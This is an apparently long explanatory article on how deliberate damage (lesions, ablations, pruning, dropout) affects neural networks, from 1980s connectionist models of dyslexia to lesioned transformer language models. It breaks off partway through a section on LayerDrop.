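# Which architectural properties make neural networks fragile or robust to internal lesions

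## What is a lesion in a neural network, and how is tolerance to it measured?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are learned from examples during training. A lesion, a term borrowed from neurology, is deliberate damage to the inside of a trained network. An experimenter deletes parts of the network, or zeroes or scrambles some of its numbers, and then tests what it can still do. Cognitive scientists have lesioned small networks since the late 1980s to imitate the effects of brain injury. Engineers remove parts of large networks to reduce the computation they need, and interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their outputs, disable parts to learn what those parts do.

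The effects of lesions vary widely. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a language model can lose most of its attention heads, the parts that carry information from word to word, with little harm, but that losing a handful of critical neurons can reduce its output to repetitive noise. Results differ partly because the networks have different architectures and training, and partly because experimenters damage different parts by different amounts and test different abilities afterwards.

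### The parts of a network

The smallest working part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to give one output number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights. Units are arranged in layers. In the simple design that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui analysed in *When Neurons Fail* (2017), each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before it.

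Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer reads this list and adds the result of its computation back to it. A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens and consists of attention heads working in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately and consists of ordinary units. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

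Studies do not always define a "unit" the same way. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one of the 5,120 positions in the model's residual stream, together with every weight in the layer that lines up with that position. Damaging 10% of these units therefore affects both attention and the MLP. In other studies, a neuron is a single number inside an attention head, so damaging 10% of neurons is a much narrower lesion.

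Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Both fine-tuning and lesions change the model's weights, but only fine-tuning does so to reduce errors on the new data.

### Kinds of lesion

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys how modellers damage connectionist networks, small networks that serve as models of human cognition. It lists five methods, each with a single number that sets the amount of damage. Researchers who study transformers use a sixth method, removing whole layers.

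| Lesion | What the experimenter does | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | Sets randomly chosen weights to zero | Chance that any one weight goes |
| Deleting units | Zeroes all outgoing weights of randomly chosen units | Chance that any one unit goes |
| Noise on weights | Adds a random number to each weight, once | Spread of the noise |
| Noise on activations | Adds fresh random numbers to unit outputs as the network runs | Spread of the noise |
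| Scaling weights | Multiplies all weights by one factor between 0 and 1 | The factor |
| Skipping layers | Takes a layer out, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged | Number of layers |

Most lesions are partly random, so two of the same size can hit different weights and do different amounts of harm. Because the result from one damaged network is weak evidence, experimenters repeat each level of damage many times and average the results. Yang and colleagues tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level in a model that names pictures, with 50 random draws for each.

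Two procedures that are both called weight noise can alter a network differently. Guest and colleagues added noise of the same size to every weight. Yang and colleagues multiplied each affected weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This multiplication changes large weights the most, and even at a standard deviation of 1.1, nearly one affected weight in five changes sign. Weight noise is also a candidate predictor of forgetting in fine-tuning.

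Zeroing has a similar problem. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix at a time and left the other weights unchanged. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, normally scales up the remaining units to keep the average signal constant. Without that correction, zeroing half the weights also roughly halves the average signal, so the lesion includes some weight scaling even if the experimenter only meant to remove connections.

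### Ablations and what replaces the missing part

An ablation is a lesion whose purpose is to find out what a part does. The experimenter takes away the part's output and looks at which abilities suffer. But the rest of the network still expects a number there, and something has to fill the gap. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero.
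- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value it takes on some other, randomly drawn input.

Zero ablation removes a part of a model by setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part of a trained model. Suppose a head adds about 5 to some position in the residual stream whatever the text. That 5 carries no information, but later layers were trained with it in place, and zeroing the head removes it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain why zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation: all parts share one stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant part can push relevant ones into states that never occurred in training.

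Li and Janson divide the harm from ablating a part into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the part was computing about the current input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by feeding later parts false or incoherent information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least, using GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences that call for the right one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. So for a typical part on this task, roughly nine-tenths of the damage measured under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

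Resampling uses values that the part really produces, but it can still be the most destructive of the three ablations. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time when intact. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was still 48% to 51% when their values were replaced with zero, the mean or the neuron's most common value, but only 18% to 27% when they were replaced with resampled values. The resampling drew on random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, which probably does more damage than drawing on ordinary prompts. The gap was much smaller in an image model. It seems safest to treat the three ablations as different amounts of damage rather than as three measurements of the same quantity.

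### Are the kinds of damage interchangeable?

Early connectionist work suggested that different kinds of damage have equivalent effects, and most modellers then picked one kind without comment. Guest and colleagues tested this by damaging each of two existing models in several ways.

One was a model of knowledge about objects, in which a central group of units links the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 animals, fruits and artefacts. The model was tested by giving it an object's visual features and reading off the name. The team trained 20 copies on each of two sets of object descriptions, then damaged each copy ten times at each level of severity. After training on the first set, cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more. This matched a published result that had been used to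 explain why two brain diseases affect patients differently. After training on the second set, noise still impaired the naming of animals more, but by a smaller margin, and cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more.

The two sets came from the same line of research and looked nearly alike, but one described each animal with about 42 features and the other with about 36. When Guest and colleagues raised the number in the second set, the model behaved as it had with the first. The effects are small. Across 20 new versions of the second set, they held up clearly for cutting and noise, but not for deleting units or scaling weights.

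The second model carries out the steps of making tea or coffee. When mild, four of the five kinds of damage led the model to omit or insert whole subtasks, such as adding cream. When heavier, they also broke up the steps within subtasks. The fifth kind, scaling, had no effect until the factor fell below 0.88 for coffee or 0.49 for tea, and then caused only omissions.

Different kinds of damage can be expected to have different effects because they change the weights in different ways. In the object model, about half the weights are positive and half negative, so cutting connections at random removes inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling weakens all connections but keeps their relative strengths. Noise disturbs every connection, including those that were close to zero. Whether these differences affect behaviour depends on what the network has learned. An experimenter therefore can't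 ignore the kind of damage, but also can't attribute a result to it without trying another kind and another training set.

### Tolerance as a curve

Lesion tolerance is how much of a specified ability remains after a specified kind and amount of damage. It is best drawn as a curve, with the amount of damage, or dose d, on the horizontal axis and the remaining share of performance, P(d)/P(0), on the vertical axis, where P(d) is the average score over repeated lesions at that dose. The score expected from guessing belongs on the same graph, because a model that falls from 75% to 25% on a four-choice test keeps a third of its original score but does no better than guessing.

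Measuring accuracy at only one lesion size can misrepresent a network's tolerance. In the experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues, Mistral 7B kept 80% of its accuracy with half its attention neurons zeroed, but only 16% with nine-tenths zeroed. The image model kept 61% with half zeroed and under 1% with nine-tenths zeroed.

A simple example is a network in which ten units each add 0.1 to a total, and the answer is right as long as the total stays above 0.55. The intact network has a total of 1.0. Removing four units lowers it to 0.6, and the answer is still right. Removing a fifth lowers it to 0.5, and the network fails. If one unit supplied the whole 1.0 instead, the intact network would behave identically, but it would fail as soon as that unit was removed.

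El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved a general version for a network with one layer of units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the network's error is at most ε′ and its user can accept an error of ε, it tolerates the loss of any N units provided that

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w,

where w is the largest weight from any unit to the output. The top of the fraction is the spare margin. In the ten-unit case that margin is 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4.5, hence four units. With the single unit the same sum gives 0.45, hence none. Extra units alone do not buy tolerance under this bound. It takes spare margin, and no unit that carries too much of the total.

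The word "any" in the theorem includes the worst possible choice of units. A third network might have one unit that adds 0.5 and five that add 0.1 each, again totalling 1.0. It still works five times out of six after losing one random unit, and two times out of three after losing two. A targeted lesion that removes the largest unit always breaks it. When all units are equal, random and targeted lesions give the same curve, and the more uneven the units are, the further the two curves separate. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) handles the random case by bounding the average error instead of the worst error.

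### What a claim of robustness has to name

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a lesion result in enough detail to serve as an example. They zeroed five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by a search for the heads that matter most to arithmetic, and did not retrain the model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points, while the average on four general language tests fell by 1.0 point. Changing any of these details changes the numbers, often drastically.

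The effect of a lesion depends on which part of the network is damaged. Elsewhere in the same model, removing a single head in the second layer lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics and 38 on the general tests. Depth also matters. In the one-billion-weight models that Roll and colleagues lesioned, damage beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on the language symptoms they scored. The kind of breakdown also depends on what is removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes searches for lesions that make a model's speech resemble that of patients with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. With the same classifier guiding the search, removing heads achieved this in 38 of 42 settings and removing weights in 25.

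The amount of damage has to be judged relative to the size of the model. Roll and colleagues produced clear symptoms in their small models by damaging one matrix in one layer. In a model with seven billion weights, they detected no symptoms from ablation within a single layer and had to damage several layers at once.

How the experimenter chooses the targets may matter most of all. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking up to 1,000 random MLP neurons caused no collapse, only a mild rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares random and targeted damage at the same dose of 2%. Random lesions left conversation largely coherent, while targeted ones reduced it to simple agreement, repetition or irrelevant replies. Surviving one targeted attack is still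 weak evidence about the worst case, because the damage depends on how well the search picks its targets. Lesioning the five heads that Bair and colleagues found with their quick method lowered performance by 40.6 points, while lesioning five found by a much slower search, which tested heads one by one, lowered it by 55.4.

Measured tolerance also depends on which ability is tested, and multiple-choice scores alone will overstate how much a damaged model can still do. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and fine-tuned the rest. The model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on tests where it only had to rate given answers, but 63.4% on tests where it had to write the answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the same gap on identical questions. After pruning, models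 often could no longer produce an answer that they still picked correctly from a list.

If a network is retrained after a lesion, its score reflects what it can recover as well as what survived the damage. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui exclude retraining from their definition of tolerance because a flight controller cannot stop to learn. Engineers who prune models usually allow it. In a test by Shrestha and colleagues, removing layers reduced the Llama model's score on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training problems, with solutions written by the intact model, raised the score to as much as 51.5%. A paper could report the score from before or after fine-tuning as the effect of the lesion. The procedure doesn't always restore most of the lost performance. A Mistral model that had scored 46.1% before pruning recovered only to 11.3%.

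## What did lesions to small connectionist networks show?

In the 1980s, the researchers who built connectionist networks claimed that a network that spreads each piece of knowledge over many connections should get only slightly worse with each connection it loses, much as patients with a slowly advancing brain disease keep part of an ability for years. This gradual decline is called graceful degradation. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, often stops altogether when one instruction is deleted. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1983 paper by Hinton and Sejnowski as an early source for graceful degradation and reports it in a model of knowledge about objects, whose scores held up under the first small lesions.

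Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that the reason is mostly arithmetic. An output unit adds up contributions, each a weight times an activation. If every contribution is a small fraction of the total, losing one barely changes the total, and it takes many losses to turn a right answer into a wrong one. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound rests on the same condition, but they measured a unit only by the size of its weight. In a trained network, contributions also cancel. For example, a total of 1 can be the sum of +6 and −5, so losing the −5 makes the total six times too large, and losing the +6 makes it negative.

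### A reading network with attractors

The best-known early lesion study concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) gives the example of reading "river" as "ocean". Virtually all of these patients also make visual errors, in which they confuse words that look alike. This is puzzling because errors of meaning suggest damage to the store of meanings, while visual errors suggest damage to the recognition of letters.

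Hinton and Shallice (1991) reproduced the combination in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, which Guest and colleagues place among the earliest uses of the technique. Their network received the letters of a word on one layer of units. A hidden layer, between input and output, passed the signal to a layer of meaning units, each of which stood for a property of the thing named. The meaning units also exchanged signals with a group of "clean-up" units, and activity went round this loop several times before the network produced its output.

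A loop of this kind can learn attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that the network moves towards and then stays in. Training made the meaning of each known word an attractor, so the first pass from letters to meaning only had to land somewhere near the right pattern, and the loop did the rest. All the starting patterns that lead to one attractor form its basin of attraction. (This is a region of activity patterns in a network whose weights stay fixed, unlike the basins in weight space that come up in discussions of fine-tuning.)

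Hinton and Shallice removed connections, removed units or added noise to weights in different parts of the network. Damage almost anywhere produced both errors of meaning and visual errors. Words with similar meanings have similar patterns over the meaning units, so their basins are adjacent. If a lesion moves the starting pattern or the border between two basins, the network can settle into the neighbouring meaning. Visual errors arise because words with similar spellings send similar signals through the same weights. "Cat" and "cot" therefore start from nearby patterns, and the trained loop has to separate them. A small shift is enough to send "cat" to the meaning of "cot", even when the damage is in the loop and the letters arrive intact.

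*Attractor Dynamics in Word Recognition* links the patients' errors to those of ordinary readers, who make the same two kinds of mistake when the words they see are degraded. The undamaged network also makes these mistakes when its input is degraded. After a lesion, the feedback loop can correct a small error completely, but past a certain point it turns a slightly wrong pattern into a well-formed wrong answer.

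### What double dissociations depend on

Neuropsychologists infer the structure of the mind from double dissociations, in which two patients have opposite impairments. Bullinaria gives the example of patient KT, who read every regular word and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, and patient WB, who read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from such pairs that the mind has two modules, in this case one for known words and one for spelling rules, and that each patient has lost a different one. A double dissociation is not enough to support that conclusion if a lesioned network without modules can produce the same pattern.

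Some small networks of the 1970s and 1980s produced double dissociations when damaged. Bullinaria and Chater (1995) argued that this happened because the networks were small. When they damaged small networks, performance on individual items fluctuated wildly, and either regular or irregular items could fail first. As they enlarged the networks, the double dissociations gave way to single ones, in which irregular items failed before regular ones.

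Bullinaria's later simulations show why the order is stable. The network had 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. It learned 200 regular items, which followed one of two simple rules, and 20 irregular ones with random answers. Half of each group appeared 20 times as often in training as the other half. The network learned regular and frequent items first, and lost them last when damaged.

In a model of reading aloud, training on "dint" also improves the reading of "tint", because both words need the same weight changes for "-int". Training on "pint" makes the reading of "tint" worse. Weight changes for regular words add up, while those for irregular words partly cancel. Regular words therefore end training with totals well past the point where the answer would change, which gives them more of the spare margin described earlier. Two abilities in the same network can differ greatly in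 lesion tolerance simply because the training data supported one more than the other.

Bullinaria also found that in a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions to an output were much larger than their sum, while in one with 100 hidden units trained on the same task, very few were. A unit with such a large individual effect acts as a small module, so a lesion that hits it produces a specific deficit. Avoiding this took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task. Removing a random fraction of connections has nearly the same effect as shrinking all the weights in a large distributed network, where the losses average out, but not in a small one.

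Network size matters mainly because spare units tend to make individual contributions small. This finding comes from networks with one hidden layer and simple tasks, so other large networks may not spread their contributions evenly. But the ratio C can be checked directly in any network.

Plaut's *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. His network mapped the letters of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds, with clean-up loops at the last two stages. Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mostly harmed the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mostly harmed the reading of concrete words. Patients show both patterns. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut had given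 concrete words more properties than abstract ones, so they made more use of the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on the direct route.

Bullinaria sees this as a disagreement about the word "module". In his view, the two lesion sites are different parts of the network that contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, so damaging them should have opposite effects, and each site on its own behaves as he and Chater predicted. This seems right about the average result. But Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, and random lesions to the same pathway could sometimes produce either deficit, which looks a lot like the instability that Bullinaria and Chater found in small networks. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* shows that lesioning a network at random often enough can produce a pair of opposite cases. It uses another network that has a single mechanism,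 and the apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve.

The other apparent exception was Marchman's 1993 model of English past tenses, which lost regular verbs before irregular ones. She had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and in Bullinaria's simulations a large enough difference in frequency outweighed regularity.

Bullinaria then found a real exception to the original claim. He trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. At a frequency ratio of about 30 to 1, light damage mostly impaired regular items and heavy damage mostly impaired irregular ones. The switch came at different levels of damage for removing hidden units and removing connections, so by choosing the right amount of each, he obtained a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. This required two carefully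 balanced properties of the items and two kinds of damage, so it may be rare, although irregular words in real languages do tend to be frequent. Chater later concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence.

### Damage to one half or to both

Removing much of one side of a brain region often does little harm, while partial damage to both sides can be devastating. Schapiro and colleagues found an explanation for this difference in their networks other than the obvious one, which is that both sides might store the same information.

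Their main model linked the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 objects through 64 hidden units, split into two halves. The network had 90% of the possible connections within each half but only 10% of those between the halves. The team cut connections in both halves with some probability, or in one half with twice that probability, so that the total damage was the same. Across ten trained networks, damage to both halves impaired picture naming and word-picture matching much more than damage to one half. Even the complete loss of one half had a fairly small effect, especially after some retraining.

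A simpler network without feedback allowed them to work out why. The name and the picture of an object should evoke the same pattern over the hidden units. Suppose the two patterns start out identical, with a similarity of 1, and a half keeps a share R of its incoming connections. Two things then happen to that half. The similarity between its two patterns falls to R. The patterns also become weaker, and the weight of that half in the overall comparison falls in proportion to R. With R₁ and R₂ for the two halves, the overall similarity is

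(R₁² + R₂²) / (R₁ + R₂).

If both halves lose 50% of their connections, the formula gives a similarity of 0.5. If one half loses all its connections and the other loses none, the similarity is 1, because the damaged half no longer sends any signal. Partial damage to only one half does some harm, because that half still sends a distorted signal strong enough to matter, but the similarity never drops below about 0.83 and rises again as the signal weakens. Accuracy does not follow similarity exactly, but the simulated networks showed the same advantage for damage on one side.

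Schapiro and colleagues tested the redundancy explanation separately. They left all connections intact and ignored some hidden units when comparing the patterns, either a certain number in each half or twice that number in one half. The two conditions did not differ reliably, so the two halves were no more redundant with each other than each was within itself. A unit that has lost half its inputs keeps sending wrong signals, whereas a missing unit sends nothing. Li and Janson make the same distinction in transformers between spoofing and deletion, as described above.

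Feedback made this network more fragile. In the version with recurrent connections, which carry activity back to units it has already passed through, a distorted pattern went through the damaged weights repeatedly and became more distorted each time. Most of this distortion did not spread to the healthy side because there were few connections between the halves. Feedback can therefore clean up errors, as in the reading network, or compound them, depending partly on whether the loop itself is damaged. When the team removed whole units from a recurrent network, they used 400 hidden units because smaller networks often distribute information unevenly and losing a single unit can have large effects.

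### Why retraining on some items restores others

A damaged network that gives wrong answers may still hold most of what it learned. Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) showed this with a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It had learned to link written words to meanings. When they damaged it and retrained it on all but two of the words, it also improved on those two. *Grapheme-Sememe Synthetic Word Reading*, a modern re-implementation, repeats the experiment with 20 arbitrary word-meaning pairs. Zeroing half the weights and retraining on 18 pairs partly restores the other two. Since the pairs follow no rule, the network could not have worked out those two from the other 18.

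In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random associations until it had learned them perfectly. They then trained it on five unrelated associations, which disturbed the weights and damaged the old knowledge. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, the other 50 improved almost as much in the early stages of retraining. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten and tested the other 90.

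Each connection in their network had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that faded back to zero. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the disturbance, restoring the old associations without permanently overwriting the new ones. But untrained items recover because the associations share weights, and this happens with or without fast weights.

In a simple example, an output unit has three inputs. Association A switches on the first and second inputs, and association B switches on the second and third. Damage adds 0.4 to the second weight, so the unit's output is 0.4 too high for both associations. Retraining on A alone lowers the first and second weights by 0.2 each, which corrects A. This also halves B's error to 0.2, even though B was not retrained.

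Repairing A can also harm B. If the damage had raised only the first weight, B would have been unharmed, and repairing A would have introduced an error of 0.2 in B. Hinton and Plaut showed geometrically that when the disturbance is random, improvement is more likely than harm, whatever the size of the disturbance. The amount of improvement depends on how much the two associations' inputs overlap. If they use completely separate inputs, repairing one does nothing for the other. In *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), Stone and Jupp proved for their network models that such recovery necessarily follows from storing associations in a distributed way.

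*Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* retrained a damaged reading model and found that both relearning and its spread to words left out of the retraining varied considerably with the location of the lesion. A low score just after damage is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone. The same problem arises in attempts to make language models unlearn things.

### Do damaged language models resemble patients?

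Several groups have recently applied the old lesioning method to transformers, which were not built to model the brain. In the most extensive comparison, Roll and colleagues collected 112,426 outputs from their five lesioned one-billion-weight models. They used an automatic scorer, validated against human experts, to check each output for symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 human texts in the same way, 1,000 from each of five patient groups and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

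| Symptom | Human texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that experts had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human speech, compared with three in the models' outputs. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

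The high rate of repetition is probably the least reliable of these results. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that this setting makes its base models loop even without a lesion. When Roll and colleagues switched one model to random sampling with a repetition penalty, the loops caused by lesions to one of the MLP matrices disappeared. The same problem may also inflate the finding that instruction-tuned models (fine-tuned to follow requests) had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions. The proportions of the different symptoms stayed similar, so instruction tuning seems to have changed how often the damaged models failed more than how they failed.

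Yang and colleagues report closer matches, reproducing the error profiles of individual patients in a picture-naming task. Damage to early layers stopped their model from responding, damage to middle layers caused errors of meaning, and damage to late layers produced invented words. Naming one picture is a much narrower test than producing connected speech, though, so the match may not extend to conversation.

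*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for lesions that would make a model's connected speech resemble a chosen type of aphasia. Eleven models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a classifier trained on patients' transcripts and typical machine gibberish scored each answer. Each search first disabled every attention head separately and ranked the heads by that score. It then disabled heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half, and finally restored any heads that did not need to be disabled. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the rest ended in gibberish.

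Despite this success, follow-up tests suggest that the types of aphasia do not each correspond to their own set of heads. Lesions for Broca's aphasia, in which speech is broken and effortful, and for Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense, shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. On other prompts, the lesions still damaged language in general, and the models answered a median of 4 of 15 short questions correctly, down from 8.5. But the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The most likely explanation is the one that *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* gives for small networks. A search through many possible lesions will find one that pushes a particular answer over a threshold, whether or not the model has a part for the impaired function.

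The same team also added a fixed pattern, computed from patients' transcripts, to the residual stream of intact models. The classifier then found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned instead. The difference between the two types of aphasia seems to exist in the models' activations, but removing heads is a poor way to isolate it.

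## Do dropout and pruning show that a trained network is redundant?

Bullinaria's networks spread their knowledge evenly only when they had far more hidden units than the task required. Dropout, which switches off random units throughout training, also tends to spread a network's knowledge more evenly. Pruning usually happens after training, when engineers delete weights, often half of them or more, and find that the network still works nearly as well. A network can survive the loss of a part because other parts carry the same information, or because that part contributed little. Only the first is redundancy, though people often take both dropout and pruning as evidence that trained networks are redundant.

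### How dropout works

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed the method as a cure for overfitting, in which a network fits the accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The procedure is:

1. For each training example, keep every unit with probability p and switch off the others. For hidden units, p is usually between 0.5 and 0.8.
2. Run the example through this thinned network and measure the error.
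3. Adjust the weights that took part, then draw a new random selection for the next example.
4. After training, keep all the units but multiply their outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same average signal as before.

A unit that is useful only in combination with particular partners does not help when dropout turns those partners off, so training favours units that help in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things rather than become copies of one another. They compared copying to repeating a message over a noisy line, which protects the message but wastes capacity.

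### The penalty on squared weights

For a linear model, we can calculate the average effect of dropout. The model predicts a target y with the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ are the inputs and wᵢ their weights. Dropout multiplies each input by a random number rᵢ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the prediction becomes Z = Σ rᵢwᵢxᵢ.

For any random Z, the average of (y − Z)² equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of Z. The average prediction is p Σ wᵢxᵢ. Each rᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and because the draws are independent, their contributions to the variance add up. The average error is therefore

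(y − p Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Writing vᵢ = pwᵢ for the weights that the model uses after training turns this into

(y − Σ vᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ vᵢ²xᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary error of the full model. The second penalizes squared weights, more heavily for inputs that tend to be large. The factor in front of this penalty is 0.25 when p is 0.8 and rises to 1 when p falls to 0.5.

Suppose a model has two inputs that are always identical, both equal to 1, and the target is also 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the right output, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 for the first pair and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the second, so dropout favours the even split. (The exact minimum is 1/3 each, because the penalty shrinks the weights as well as evening them out.)

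After losing either input, the even model keeps half the signal, while the uneven model keeps all or none of it, depending on which input is lost. Averaged over the two possible losses, both models keep half, so dropout improves the worst case without changing the average. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound, it reduces the largest weight without adding spare margin. If the correct answer required a total above 0.55, the even model would fail after either loss, while the uneven one would survive one of the two. Spreading the signal helps more when more inputs share it, since losing one of ten identical inputs removes only a tenth of the signal.

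Srivastava and colleagues note that deep networks have no such simple formula. The example also depends on the two inputs carrying the same information. If they differed, the model could not even out its weights without changing its output.

### How far the protection goes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, suspected that dropout protects a network only against losses about as large as those imposed during training. A network could store just enough copies of each piece of information to survive those losses, and would then fail once a lesion removed all the copies. To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits while dropping 10%, 20% or 30% of the units. Some networks were given the correct labels and others randomly shuffled ones, which they could learn only by memorizing each image.

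The memorizing networks and the networks trained on correct labels both kept nearly all their accuracy on the training images as long as the share of ablated units stayed below the dropout rate. Slightly above that rate, the memorizing networks began to fail. The networks trained on correct labels tolerated much more ablation, and about the same amount at all three dropout rates. Their extra tolerance therefore probably came from the regularity of the data, as it did for Bullinaria's regular items.

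Morcos and colleagues also found differences in tolerance to ablation among networks trained without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks with varied training settings, tolerance (the area under the ablation curve) and accuracy on new images correlated at 0.91. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard average and spread during training, also made networks more tolerant.

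These curves come from replacing activations with zero. In these image networks, replacing them with their average did more harm than zeroing them, whereas in transformers zeroing is usually more harmful. How strongly a unit responded to one class of image also poorly predicted how important the unit was to the network. In one network, the more selective units tended to matter less.

Measuring redundancy directly requires separating it from other ways neurons share information. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) divided the information in pairs of neurons into parts, including redundant information, which is available from either neuron alone, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. Each of their small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, learned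 one of two tasks. In the COPY task, the network outputs the first of two binary inputs. In the XOR task, it outputs whether the two inputs differ, which can't be determined from either input alone.

Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both the COPY and XOR tasks. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. XOR networks trained with dropout still failed quickly when the most synergistic neurons were removed first, but they tolerated the loss of the least synergistic ones much better. A network could in principle hold several complete copies of the XOR computation. Ten neurons per layer may leave little room for that, so larger networks might be less fragile on such tasks.

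Dropout can't explain why current large language models survive lesions, because their developers generally don't use it in the main phase of training. These models see most of their training text only once, so they overfit very little. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout, and those trained without it predicted text better. They also found that one method of editing facts worked slightly better on the models trained without dropout, while a second method showed no difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, but they did not look for these copies directly.

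### Training with whole layers missing

The same idea works for larger parts of a network. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips randomly chosen transformer layers at each training step. They trained a 16-layer language model with a LayerDrop rate of 20%, then removed every other layer and tested the remaining eight without retraining.

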